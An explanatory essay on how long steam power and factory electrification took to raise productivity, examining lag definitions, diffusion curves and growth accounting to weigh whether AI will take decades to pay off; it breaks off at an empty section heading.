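# How long general-purpose technologies take from invention to practical effect, and whether AI will take as long

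## What a general-purpose technology is and how its lag is measured

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts many further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s, and others used it to explain how a few technologies can drive growth for long periods.

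The early versions of all three were slow to pay off. Many people argue from this history that general-purpose technologies take 40 to 100 years to get from invention to practical effect, so artificial intelligence (AI) will too. Whether the argument holds depends on how one measures the delay and whether the causes of the old delays apply to AI.

The range of 40 to 100 years is a loose summary of several findings, most of them about one technology, and appears to have no single author. Jason Crawford comes close to it in the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024). He counts about a hundred years from Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 to steamships and locomotives, more than fifty to the wide use of engines in factories, and about fifty from the electric motor to the remaking of factory production. For AI he guesses "decades". The economic historian Paul David put the electrification of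 American factories at roughly forty years, according to Buteau. Cross-country studies find an average lag of 41 to 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country.

Popular accounts measure the lag more loosely. Smart Business' *What past tech revolutions teach us about AI* cites the nearly 40 years between the commercialisation of electricity and the wide adoption of the electric motor. An article in Quality Digest counts "about half a century" from Alan Turing's theoretical proposal in 1936 to 1982, when *Time* put the computer on its cover. A writer in the newsletter Interconnects places AI in the first five years of a 50-year process.

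These numbers measure different things, even though they appear to agree. One measurement starts with a working engine, another with a theoretical proposal, and another when companies began to sell electricity. One ends with a new use for the technology and another with a magazine cover. The range "40 to 100 years" therefore doesn't specify what is supposed to have happened by year 40.

More careful writers tend to say only "decades". The economist Robin Hanson does so in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means "general-purpose technology"), where he measures the lag until effects are large enough to notice in economic growth or in the share of people who work. He quotes the opposite view from Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, to have effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary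 language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes much more than that. The computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". But Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that the gains from information technology came faster than those from steam, and infers that AI's will come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

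### The three marks, and who disputes them

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, list three characteristics that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed for a general-purpose technology: it spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb, which lacks some of these marks, to show why they matter for growth. Cheap bulbs let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed them. Once nearly every workplace had them, output per hour kept this gain, but its growth returned to the old rate. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, led to more than one gain. Replacing a factory's belts with wires and motors saved energy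 at once, and it also allowed firms to rearrange the factory, a further invention with its own gain. A general-purpose technology sets off a series of such gains, and the series lasts longer because the core technology keeps improving.

The microscope belongs to another class, the "inventions of methods of invention". Few people outside laboratories ever needed one, but it made research more productive and so sped up other inventions. A technology can belong to both classes. In a follow-up, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI belongs to both.

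Economists do not agree on the definition. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six characteristics. A general-purpose technology complements the technologies that support it, those it makes possible, and some that transform society; it has no close substitutes; it has many applications; and it starts out crude. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the condition about substitutes because gas and electricity competed hard for the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues rely on that condition to answer the historian Alexander Field, who objected that the felt-tip pen is general-purpose but trivial, while the cotton gin had one purpose and large effects. They reply that the pen has many close substitutes. Jovanovic and Rousseau accept that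 the boundary is blurred, because most technologies have each of the three marks to some degree.

The number of technologies that qualify varies accordingly. Some scholars count two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution. Baily and colleagues' 2025 paper lists sixteen across human history, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

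Researchers disagree about whether even electricity qualifies as a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents that publicly traded American companies held in the 1920s, counting how often later patents cited them and how many fields those citations came from. Electrical patents drew fewer citations than others, from a narrower range of fields, and Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not qualify. Bekar and colleagues reply that inventions can depend wholly on electricity without citing an electrical patent. That seems right, since the designer of a washing machine has no reason to cite the dynamo. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) uses Swedish industrial data instead of patents and reports that electrification had a clear effect on energy productivity in industries that used electricity for several purposes. Petralia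 (2018) judges the evidence from such tests inconclusive, as either no technology meets the theoretical criteria or the measures are wrong.

*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares electricity in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It finds that the spread of electric power brought no general productivity boost and that gains differed widely between economies, which makes it harder to find a rule about timing. This does not disqualify electricity under Bekar and colleagues' definition, because they deliberately leave out economy-wide effects. They give the example of lasers, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use, but which fitted into the existing economy without causing a long disruption.

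Other definitions do include such effects. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in a later version of their work, required a general-purpose technology to have a "protracted aggregate impact". That rule excludes the laser and keeps the slow, disruptive cases, so the average lag would be long partly because of how the cases were chosen. The rule also excludes failures. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread. The remaining cases also differ from one another. According to *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, each brings a distinct benefit. Steam was a source of power, for example, while the internet made communication easier.

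### Four dates

Separating invention, innovation and diffusion clears up much of the confusion about lags. Invention produces a method that works. Innovation turns the method into a product people can buy or use, and diffusion is the spread of that product among its possible users. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this distinction to AI and argue that methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales.

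Four dates mark the way from invention to effect:

- *Invention*: someone first makes the technology work.
- *First commercial use*: a customer first pays for it, or a firm first uses it in its business.
- *Majority use*: more than half of the possible users have it.
- *Productivity effect*: it visibly raises productivity across the economy.

A lag is the time between two dates in a technology's history. In an imaginary example, an engineer builds a working pump in 1900, and a mine makes the first purchase in 1910. Most factories own one by 1950, but economists don't find its effect in the national statistics until 1980.

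| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Invention (1900) | First commercial use (1910) | 10 years |
| First commercial use (1910) | Majority use (1950) | 40 years |
| Invention (1900) | Productivity effect (1980) | 80 years |

All three figures are correct, and a writer could quote any of them as the time the pump "took".

Real technologies rarely have such clean dates. Bekar and colleagues describe a general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge that grows over time, with no single starting point. They write that the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, and that the years between are open to argument. Jovanovic and Rousseau use a common threshold to date the start of each era. They start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 percent of the power in the median American manufacturing industry, and the information-technology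 era in 1971, when computer equipment and software reached the same share of the median industry's capital. The 2026 paper by Baily and colleagues counts from the transistor and the basic designs of the late 1940s, and finds that the productivity surge from information technology came "some fifty years later". Counting from 1971 would shorten that lag by more than twenty years.

### The diffusion curve

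Diffusion usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here s(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling at which the share levels off. The curve is steepest in year m, when the share reaches half of K, and r sets how fast the share rises. The curve is S-shaped because the number of new adopters each year depends on both how many people already have the technology, since others learn from them, and how many are left to adopt it.

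Suppose everyone adopts in the end, so that K is 100 percent, and r is 0.1 per year. The share then takes 69 years to reach 50 percent if we count from 0.1 percent, 46 years from 1 percent, and 22 years from 10 percent. The technology spreads at the same speed in all three cases, so the differences come only from the choice of starting point. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from the early part of the curve, because a technology on its way to 20 percent of users and one on its way to everybody can look almost identical while both are still rare.

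The curve also depends on what one counts. Jovanovic and Rousseau track electricity by its share of factory horsepower, which came to exceed half. They track information technology by its share of the capital stock, which was still under a tenth in 2001. Buildings and other machinery make up so much of that stock that information technology's share may never exceed half, no matter how many firms use computers.

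Adoption (how many people use a technology at all) also differs from intensity of use (how much they use it). A Gallup survey cited by Baily and colleagues (2026) found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. AI's spread among workers was therefore at the halfway mark if any use counts, but still at an early stage if only daily use counts.

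### Measuring the effect on productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same hours and equipment yield more. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, isolates the second cause. Growth accounting separates the two:

growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

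If output per hour grows by 2 percent in a year, capital per hour grows by 3 percent, and the owners of capital receive a third of national income, then the added capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth and total factor productivity accounts for the other.

A single technology's contribution to growth is likewise its share of income or cost multiplied by its growth. For equipment that firms use, economists multiply the share of national income the equipment earns by the growth in the amount of equipment per hour worked. For the industry that makes the equipment, they multiply the industry's productivity growth by its size relative to the economy. Suppose the imaginary pumps earn 0.5 percent of national income and the stock of pumps per hour worked grows by 10 percent a year. They add 0.05 percentage points to annual growth, too little to detect in the statistics. Once pumps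 earn 5 percent of income, the same 10 percent growth adds 0.5 percentage points.

So a technology can improve fast for decades and barely affect national productivity figures while its share of the economy is small. Kishtainy reports that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found this in Britain, where steam's gains came only after 1830 because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. The date of the productivity effect therefore depends partly on how large a contribution economists require before they count it.

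Estimates of this sort usually cover a whole period and do not identify a particular year. ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, cites a study's estimate that electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30 percent of American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. ITIF thinks the figure is probably too low because the data covered only a narrow part of the technologies' impact. Growth accounting also has trouble measuring the third mark of a general-purpose technology. When a firm rearranges its factory around electric motors and produces more with the same inputs, the gain is counted as the factory's own total factor productivity. An economist who credits electricity only with the income from its equipment will miss that gain.

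## Steam power in Britain

Steam is the oldest of the three standard cases, and it took the longest. By the late seventeenth century British mines were flooding badly, and the first steam engines were pumps. Thomas Savery built one around 1700, but it could lift water only about 20 feet by suction. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 could drain a deep mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods.

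Newcomen's engine was reliable and fairly easy to build, and there were about a hundred by 1733, when its patent expired. But it used a lot of fuel, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. James Watt's design, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) gives coal use of about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour for Newcomen's engine and 12.5 for Watt's. At those rates, a ten-horsepower engine running twelve hours a day would burn about 3,600 pounds of coal a day with Newcomen's design and 1,500 with Watt's.

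Mills needed an engine that could turn a shaft, and Newcomen's engine moved too unevenly to turn one well. Some mill owners used it to pump water over a waterwheel, which then drove the machines. In 1782 Watt patented an engine in which steam pushed the piston in both directions, and its steadier motion suited cotton spinning.

### Where an engine paid

Steam engines burned so much coal that they were most profitable near the mines, where coal was cheapest. Between 1775 and 1800, a county had about 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines for each extra shilling in the price of coal, after allowing for other differences between counties. The number of Watt engines had no clear link to such small price differences, presumably because they burned less coal, but counties with expensive coal still had fewer of them.

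Steam also had a strong competitor in the waterwheel, which needed no fuel. Water power remained cheaper than steam in most of the textile industry until the 1830s, according to *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002). Some ironworks used both and ran their engines to help the wheels when drought lowered the streams.

After Watt, steam power did not get cheaper for most users until after 1830. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost £20.40 a year in 1800, including fuel, labour and the engine. It cost the same in 1830, although other prices had fallen. The cost then dropped to £13.40 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

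The later savings came largely from steam at higher pressure, although the first high-pressure engines did not save coal. Richard Trevithick's engines of around 1800 had no condenser, which made them compact and cheap to install, but Nuvolari reports in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* that they burned about 25 percent more coal than Watt's.

Engineers in Cornwall had more success. Coal was very expensive there and the mines needed constant pumping, so the engineers had good reason to save fuel. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's mill owners did not follow them, because coal was much cheaper in Lancashire, the Cornish type of engine cost more to set up, and spinning needed reliable power. Crafts finds that high-pressure steam became profitable in textile mills only after the invention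 of a better boiler, the Lancashire boiler, in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more work into high-pressure steam after 1850, once the theory of heat had explained why it saved fuel. Coal use fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower per hour in the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds early in the twentieth.

A much more economical steam engine existed for decades before most factories had reason to buy one. At Lancashire's coal prices, the older engine was the better purchase, so factory owners were not simply slow to notice the new one.

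### Railways and steamships

The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including the main trunk routes, and by 1855 the value of the railways' capital equalled 30 percent of a year's national output. Railways spread much faster than steam engines in factories. If the delay is counted from the first major railway, a large economic effect came within a generation.

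Steamships took longer to become practical because they had to carry their own fuel. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships of that time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and on longer voyages the coal took up more of the space that could have held cargo. By the early 1850s, higher steam pressure had halved coal consumption, and commercial steamships began to spread. In 1870, voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were still unprofitable. By the 1890s, with better engines and hulls of cheap steel, steamships could run profitably from Britain to the Far East.

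### How much power, and how much growth

Crafts takes his figures for installed power from the historian J. W. Kanefsky. They exclude locomotive and ship engines, whose effect Crafts estimates separately.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water | Wind | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
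| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

Some accounts, including Crafts's 2002 paper and the working-paper version of his steam study, Crafts (2003), give 160,000 horsepower for 1830. The published figure of 165,000 looks right, because the working paper's total of 350,000 for steam, water and wind adds up only with the higher number. Neither figure is an exact count, because the records are poor between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when factories first had to report their engines to the government. The figure for 1870 is also uncertain, and Crafts bases his growth estimates on a lower one, 1,668,000, for the engines in use.

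Waterpower also grew, more than doubling between 1760 and 1830. By 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, steam supplied only as much power as water did.

To estimate what steam did for labour productivity (here output per worker), Crafts adds two effects. Workers had more steam-powered equipment, and that equipment delivered power or transport more cheaply. His results are in percentage points of growth a year:

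| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

From 1760 to 1830, the average was 0.014 percentage points a year. Crafts's 2004 paper does not give this average, but it can be calculated from his first two rows. Forty years at 0.01 and thirty at 0.02 add up to one percentage point over seventy years.

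The early estimates are rough. In 2002 Crafts put steam's contribution for 1800–1830 at 0.008 percentage points a year, less than half his later figure, mainly because he assumed that engines earned a smaller share of national income. Either number is tiny next to the growth of output per worker, which *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) puts at 0.31 percent a year from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92 percent from 1830 to 1860. Steam accounts for about a twentieth of the growth in the first period and, if one combines his estimates for the decades after 1830, a little under a third in the second.

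*Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), a review of the later research, finds that growth accelerated gradually, with no sudden "take-off". An influential estimate from 1962 had output per worker rising much faster in these years, by 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, which would leave room for a dramatic early effect from steam, but newer data do not show that surge.

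Crafts (2021) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that steam had a big effect on productivity, but only after a substantial lag. The University of Sussex's summary of the paper, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), gives the delay in past industrial revolutions as "up to 40 years". That fits what Crafts writes about electricity in America, but in 2004 he estimated that steam's main effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine.

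### Why a small sector cannot move the total

The years from 1800 to 1830 show how the estimates work. Stationary steam engines earned about 0.4 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives the contribution of the added engines:

0.004 × 3.9 = 0.016 percentage points a year

Crafts adds to this the gain from cheaper power. He assumes that only the Cornish engines improved in these years, and their coal savings came to about 0.02 percent of national output by the end of the period. Over thirty years that is less than 0.001 percentage points a year, so the total hardly changes, and he rounds it to 0.02 percentage points a year.

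Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, fast enough to more than triple in three decades. For steam to supply half of the growth in output per worker, or about 0.155 percentage points a year, horsepower per worker would have had to grow by about 39 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years for thirty years. This assumes that income from engines stayed at 0.4 percent of national income.

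From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker again grew by 3.9 percent a year. By then, income from stationary engines was 2.2 percent of national income, so the same multiplication gives 0.022 × 3.9 = 0.086 percentage points. The effect was more than five times as large as before, at the same rate of growth, because steam had become a bigger part of the economy.

Even a far better engine would not have escaped this limit quickly. Crafts puts the output of steam engines in 1830 at 1.7 percent of the economy. If all that power had become free, its users would have saved 1.7 percent of national output, or less than 0.06 percentage points a year when spread over thirty years. Free power would also have attracted new users, who would have mattered more in the long run, but they would first have needed mills and machines for it to drive.

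The gain from Watt's engine itself was smaller still. Crafts reports an estimate by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without the engine.

### What the national figures leave out

These estimates are averages for an economy in which most people worked without steam. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any. In industry alone, the growth of engine power added 0.09 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.02 for the whole economy. The industry figure is still modest, but it is also an average that includes many trades that used no engines. In a flooded mine, a pump could determine whether there was any output.

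Mechanisation more broadly had changed some industries a great deal by 1830. Handloom weavers earned 276 pence a week in 1805 but only 75 by 1830, as power looms took over their work. Steam was only partly responsible for such changes, since inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries that changed most, together employed just 13.4 percent of British workers even in 1851.

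Crafts's figures also leave out gains that steam made possible in other parts of the economy, which he thinks were negligible before 1850. Canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial centres, so the early railways did little to change where firms set up. He expects the omitted gains to be larger later in the century, when smoother-running engines made bigger factories practical and steamships made it easier for countries to specialise. Including them would probably raise the estimate of steam's effect, but would not date that effect any earlier.

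A different objection rests on the economic historian Robert Fogel's argument that one should not credit a technology with the ordinary return on the money invested in it, because investors could have earned the same return elsewhere. Counting only the gain from cheaper power and transport roughly halves steam's contribution after 1850, to 0.21 percentage points a year in 1850–1870 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. It cuts the contribution in 1830–1850 much further, from 0.20 to 0.04, because most of the early effect came from the amount of new railway capital. A reader who accepts Fogel's argument could therefore date the productivity effect from 1850 instead of 1830.

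### The four dates

The length of the lag depends even more on which engine counts as the invention. If a technology is invented when someone first makes it work, the lag starts with Newcomen at the latest, since his engine drained mines for decades before Watt improved it. Crafts counts from Watt, which is also defensible, because Newcomen's engine burned too much coal to ever spread through the economy. But by the same reasoning, Watt's engine wouldn't count either, because it was too expensive for most factories to run, and the lag would start with the high-pressure engines of the nineteenth century.

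Majority use here means steam supplied more than half of the country's installed power. Steam supplied 47 percent in 1830 and was growing much faster than water power, so it must have passed half within a few years. The share of firms or workers using steam would give a later date, but there are no comparable figures.

| | Counting from Newcomen | Counting from Watt |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1712 | 1769 |
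| First commercial use | 1712 | 1775 |
| Majority use | early 1830s | early 1830s |
| Productivity effect | 1830–1850, with a peak in 1850–1870 | 1830–1850, with a peak in 1850–1870 |
| Lag from invention to the start of the productivity effect | about 120 to 140 years | about 60 to 80 years |

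## Electric power in American factories

Mill owners who replaced a waterwheel with a steam engine kept the shafts and belts that carried power to their machines. Electricity eventually let factories do without the shafts and belts, which mattered far more than cheaper power. This change took about forty years from the first power stations, and much of the argument that AI will take decades is based on this history.

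The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* dates the first power stations, Thomas Edison's in New York and London, to 1881. Edison was selling electricity within a year, and factories probably began using it to drive machinery in 1883. But by 1899 only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery.

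### From one engine to a motor for each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the reports of engineers and manufacturers to reconstruct how factories changed. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or waterwheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting.

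The shafts and belts all turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. By various estimates, turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. Fire could spread between floors through the holes for the belts. Workers had to tighten the belts and fill the oilers above the shafts, and a large plant had thousands of oilers.

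Factories at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The electricity came from a dam upriver, so the mill could use water power from a distance. Small workshops saved money by switching because small steam engines wasted fuel, but in large plants a big steam engine was usually still cheaper to run. The motor ran at a steadier speed than an engine and made less dirt. But the factory's layout stayed the same, and a broken line shaft stopped as much work as before. Some owners were content with this arrangement for a long time, and a shoe factory in Maine kept it until 1962.

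In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors. A manager could shut down one group, or run one department at night, without turning every shaft in the building. Factories that switched from steam typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal.

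Group drive also changed factory buildings. Motors could hang from the ceiling or the wall, and the steam plant could move to the basement or a separate building, which left more floor space for production. Shafts no longer had to line up with one another. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts from a single shaft. Firms could put machines that did related work in the same shop, and a broken shaft stopped only one group of machines. Many manufacturers also paid less for fire insurance because their floors and walls no longer needed holes for belts.

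The coal savings hardly mattered. Fuel usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so a factory that burned a quarter less coal cut its costs by less than 1 percent.

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. This reduced power losses further but required much more motor capacity. Ten machines that each need up to 5 horsepower might never draw more than 10 horsepower together, because they rarely all work at full load at once. A single 10-horsepower motor could drive them as a group, while separate motors would need a total capacity of 50 horsepower. Devine reports that unit drive often took five to seven times the capacity of group drive. The roof could be lighter because it no longer had to hold up shafting, but equipping a plant with unit drive still usually cost somewhat more.

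Manufacturers paid more for unit drive because it raised production. They could place machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers moved materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and workers could carry portable tools to a large workpiece instead of moving it to a machine. The Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Without belts overhead, factories were brighter and cleaner, and machines ran at steadier speeds because there were no belts to slip. A breakdown stopped only one machine. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging its shafts and could keep producing during construction.

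In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These firms had chosen to convert, and the ones that reported to engineering societies were probably the more successful, so the average factory may have gained less. But even a fraction of that gain would have been worth more than any savings on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

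By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for large tools. It became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Devine infers these dates from engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used.

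### The surge of the 1920s

Paul David brought this history to economists' attention in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a short paper suggesting that computers might follow a similar course. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, he wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the change came. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set to 100.

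| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew 1.1 to 1.5 percent a year in each of the three decades before 1919, then 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital rose by about half in the 1920s, after falling for forty years as firms added buildings and equipment faster than they increased production.

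Total factor productivity measures output relative to labor and capital combined. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that it grew 0.2 percent a year in manufacturing from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth then slowed to just under 2 percent a year until 1937.

The surge was also broad. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished productivity growth that raises everything together, like yeast, from growth that comes up here and there, like mushrooms. David and Wright find that growth in the 1920s was the yeast kind, as one would expect if the cause was something that most factories used.

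To connect the surge in total factor productivity to electricity, David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, compared industries. He argues that the motors that mattered most were "secondary" motors, which drove tools and machines on the factory floor rather than supplying the plant's main power. He reports that the move to these motors was "strongly associated" with the surge.

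This evidence has limits. David uses secondary motors as a proxy for unit drive, but a motor on the factory floor could also drive a group of machines. Industries that were growing quickly for other reasons would also have built more new plants, which would have had more motors. David and Wright report another result that is more specific to electricity. Industries that electrified more of their power also got more output from each unit of capital, and the correlation strengthened during the 1920s. Unit drive should have had that effect because it removed heavy shafting, allowed lighter buildings and moved work through the plant faster.

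David also gives a mathematical reason to expect the largest effect late in the process. Suppose that conversion cuts a factory's costs by a fraction g, and that converted factories produce a share s of all output. Average cost is then 1 − gs times what it was before anyone converted, and productivity grows at this rate:

growth of total factor productivity = g × (yearly rise in s) / (1 − gs)

If s follows the logistic curve, it rises fastest at 50 percent. Productivity growth peaks a little later because the denominator keeps shrinking as s rises. With a cost saving of 25 percent, the peak comes when converted factories produce about 54 percent of output. The productivity surge began as electric motors passed half of factory power, which fits this pattern, but David's argument depends on the share of unit drive, which nobody measured.

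The size of the surge is harder to explain by conversion alone. If every factory had converted during the 1920s, and each had gained the 30 percent that Crocker reported, total factor productivity would have risen by about 2.7 percent a year. Even with these generous assumptions, that is only about half of the actual 5.3 percent. Electrified factories could keep improving after they converted, but other causes probably contributed too.

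David and Wright also call a narrow technological explanation inadequate, and they add a change in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this immigration, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes had little to do with electricity, but they coincided with its spread and suited the new factories, where an unreliable worker could disrupt a fast flow of production.

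Henry Ford's methods of mass production also spread during the 1920s. David and Wright treat them as part of electrification, because wires suited an assembly line better than shafts did. Someone who counts the assembly line as a separate invention would credit electricity with less of the productivity surge.

### Why factories waited

David's main explanation is that most firms already had working factories. He blamed the slow pace on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage quoted in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Waiting could be sensible, as a hypothetical example shows. A new electric factory costs $100,000 a year and a new steam factory of the same capacity costs $110,000, each including $30,000 for the building and equipment. A new firm saves $10,000 a year by choosing electricity. But a firm that already owns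 the steam factory has paid for the building and equipment, so if it could not sell the plant for much, it spends only $80,000 a year to keep running it. Switching would cost that firm an extra $20,000 a year until the old factory wore out.

Many firms that didn't want to rebuild added motors to their old plants. But they often kept the shafts and layout that limited what the motors could do.

The price of electricity was another obstacle. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. Small firms often couldn't afford a power plant, and many rented space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft. Electric utilities became a cheap alternative once they had steam turbines, which cost less per unit of power the larger they were, and alternating current, which they could send over long distances. David and Wright add that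 utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks.

David reports that the inflation-adjusted price of electric power fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. At these rates, the price fell by about an eighth in the first period, about half in the second, and more than half in the third. By 1919 factories ran 57 percent of their motor capacity on purchased electricity.

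Factories also needed people who knew how to design for electricity, and David lists the time it took to train them as one cause of the delay. Some utilities made up for the shortage, according to Devine. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Its sales department used engineers to sell a complete system, because a firm that simply bought motors might see little gain.

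The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had always built them to run from a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive. That year an engineer complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign. In 1928 a textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a "trend". Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but ran well at only one speed, so they became more useful as factories adopted specialised machines that needed less variation in speed.

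Several of these obstacles disappeared at once in the 1920s. Electricity was cheap, investment was high, and firms that were building anyway could choose a single-storey plant with a motor on each machine. David and Wright suspect that the First World War had delayed such building. If so, part of the surge was catching up after that delay.

They base this partly on a comparison with Japan. Japan's total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3 percent in the 1920s and 2.2 percent from 1930 to 1938. Growth peaked in the same decade as in America but changed much less abruptly. By 1930 Japan had gone further than America in replacing steam with electricity. Many of its small workshops had never had a steam engine, and the electric motor was the first machine power they could afford. That supports David's argument about old plants, since these workshops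 had no engines to write off.

Britain started late because it lacked regional power networks. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 0.6 percent before the First World War. Later adopters such as Britain could copy methods that Americans had worked out slowly, so the American lag probably overstates how long they need. However, *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared five economies and found no general productivity boost from electric power.

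### Later tests of the account

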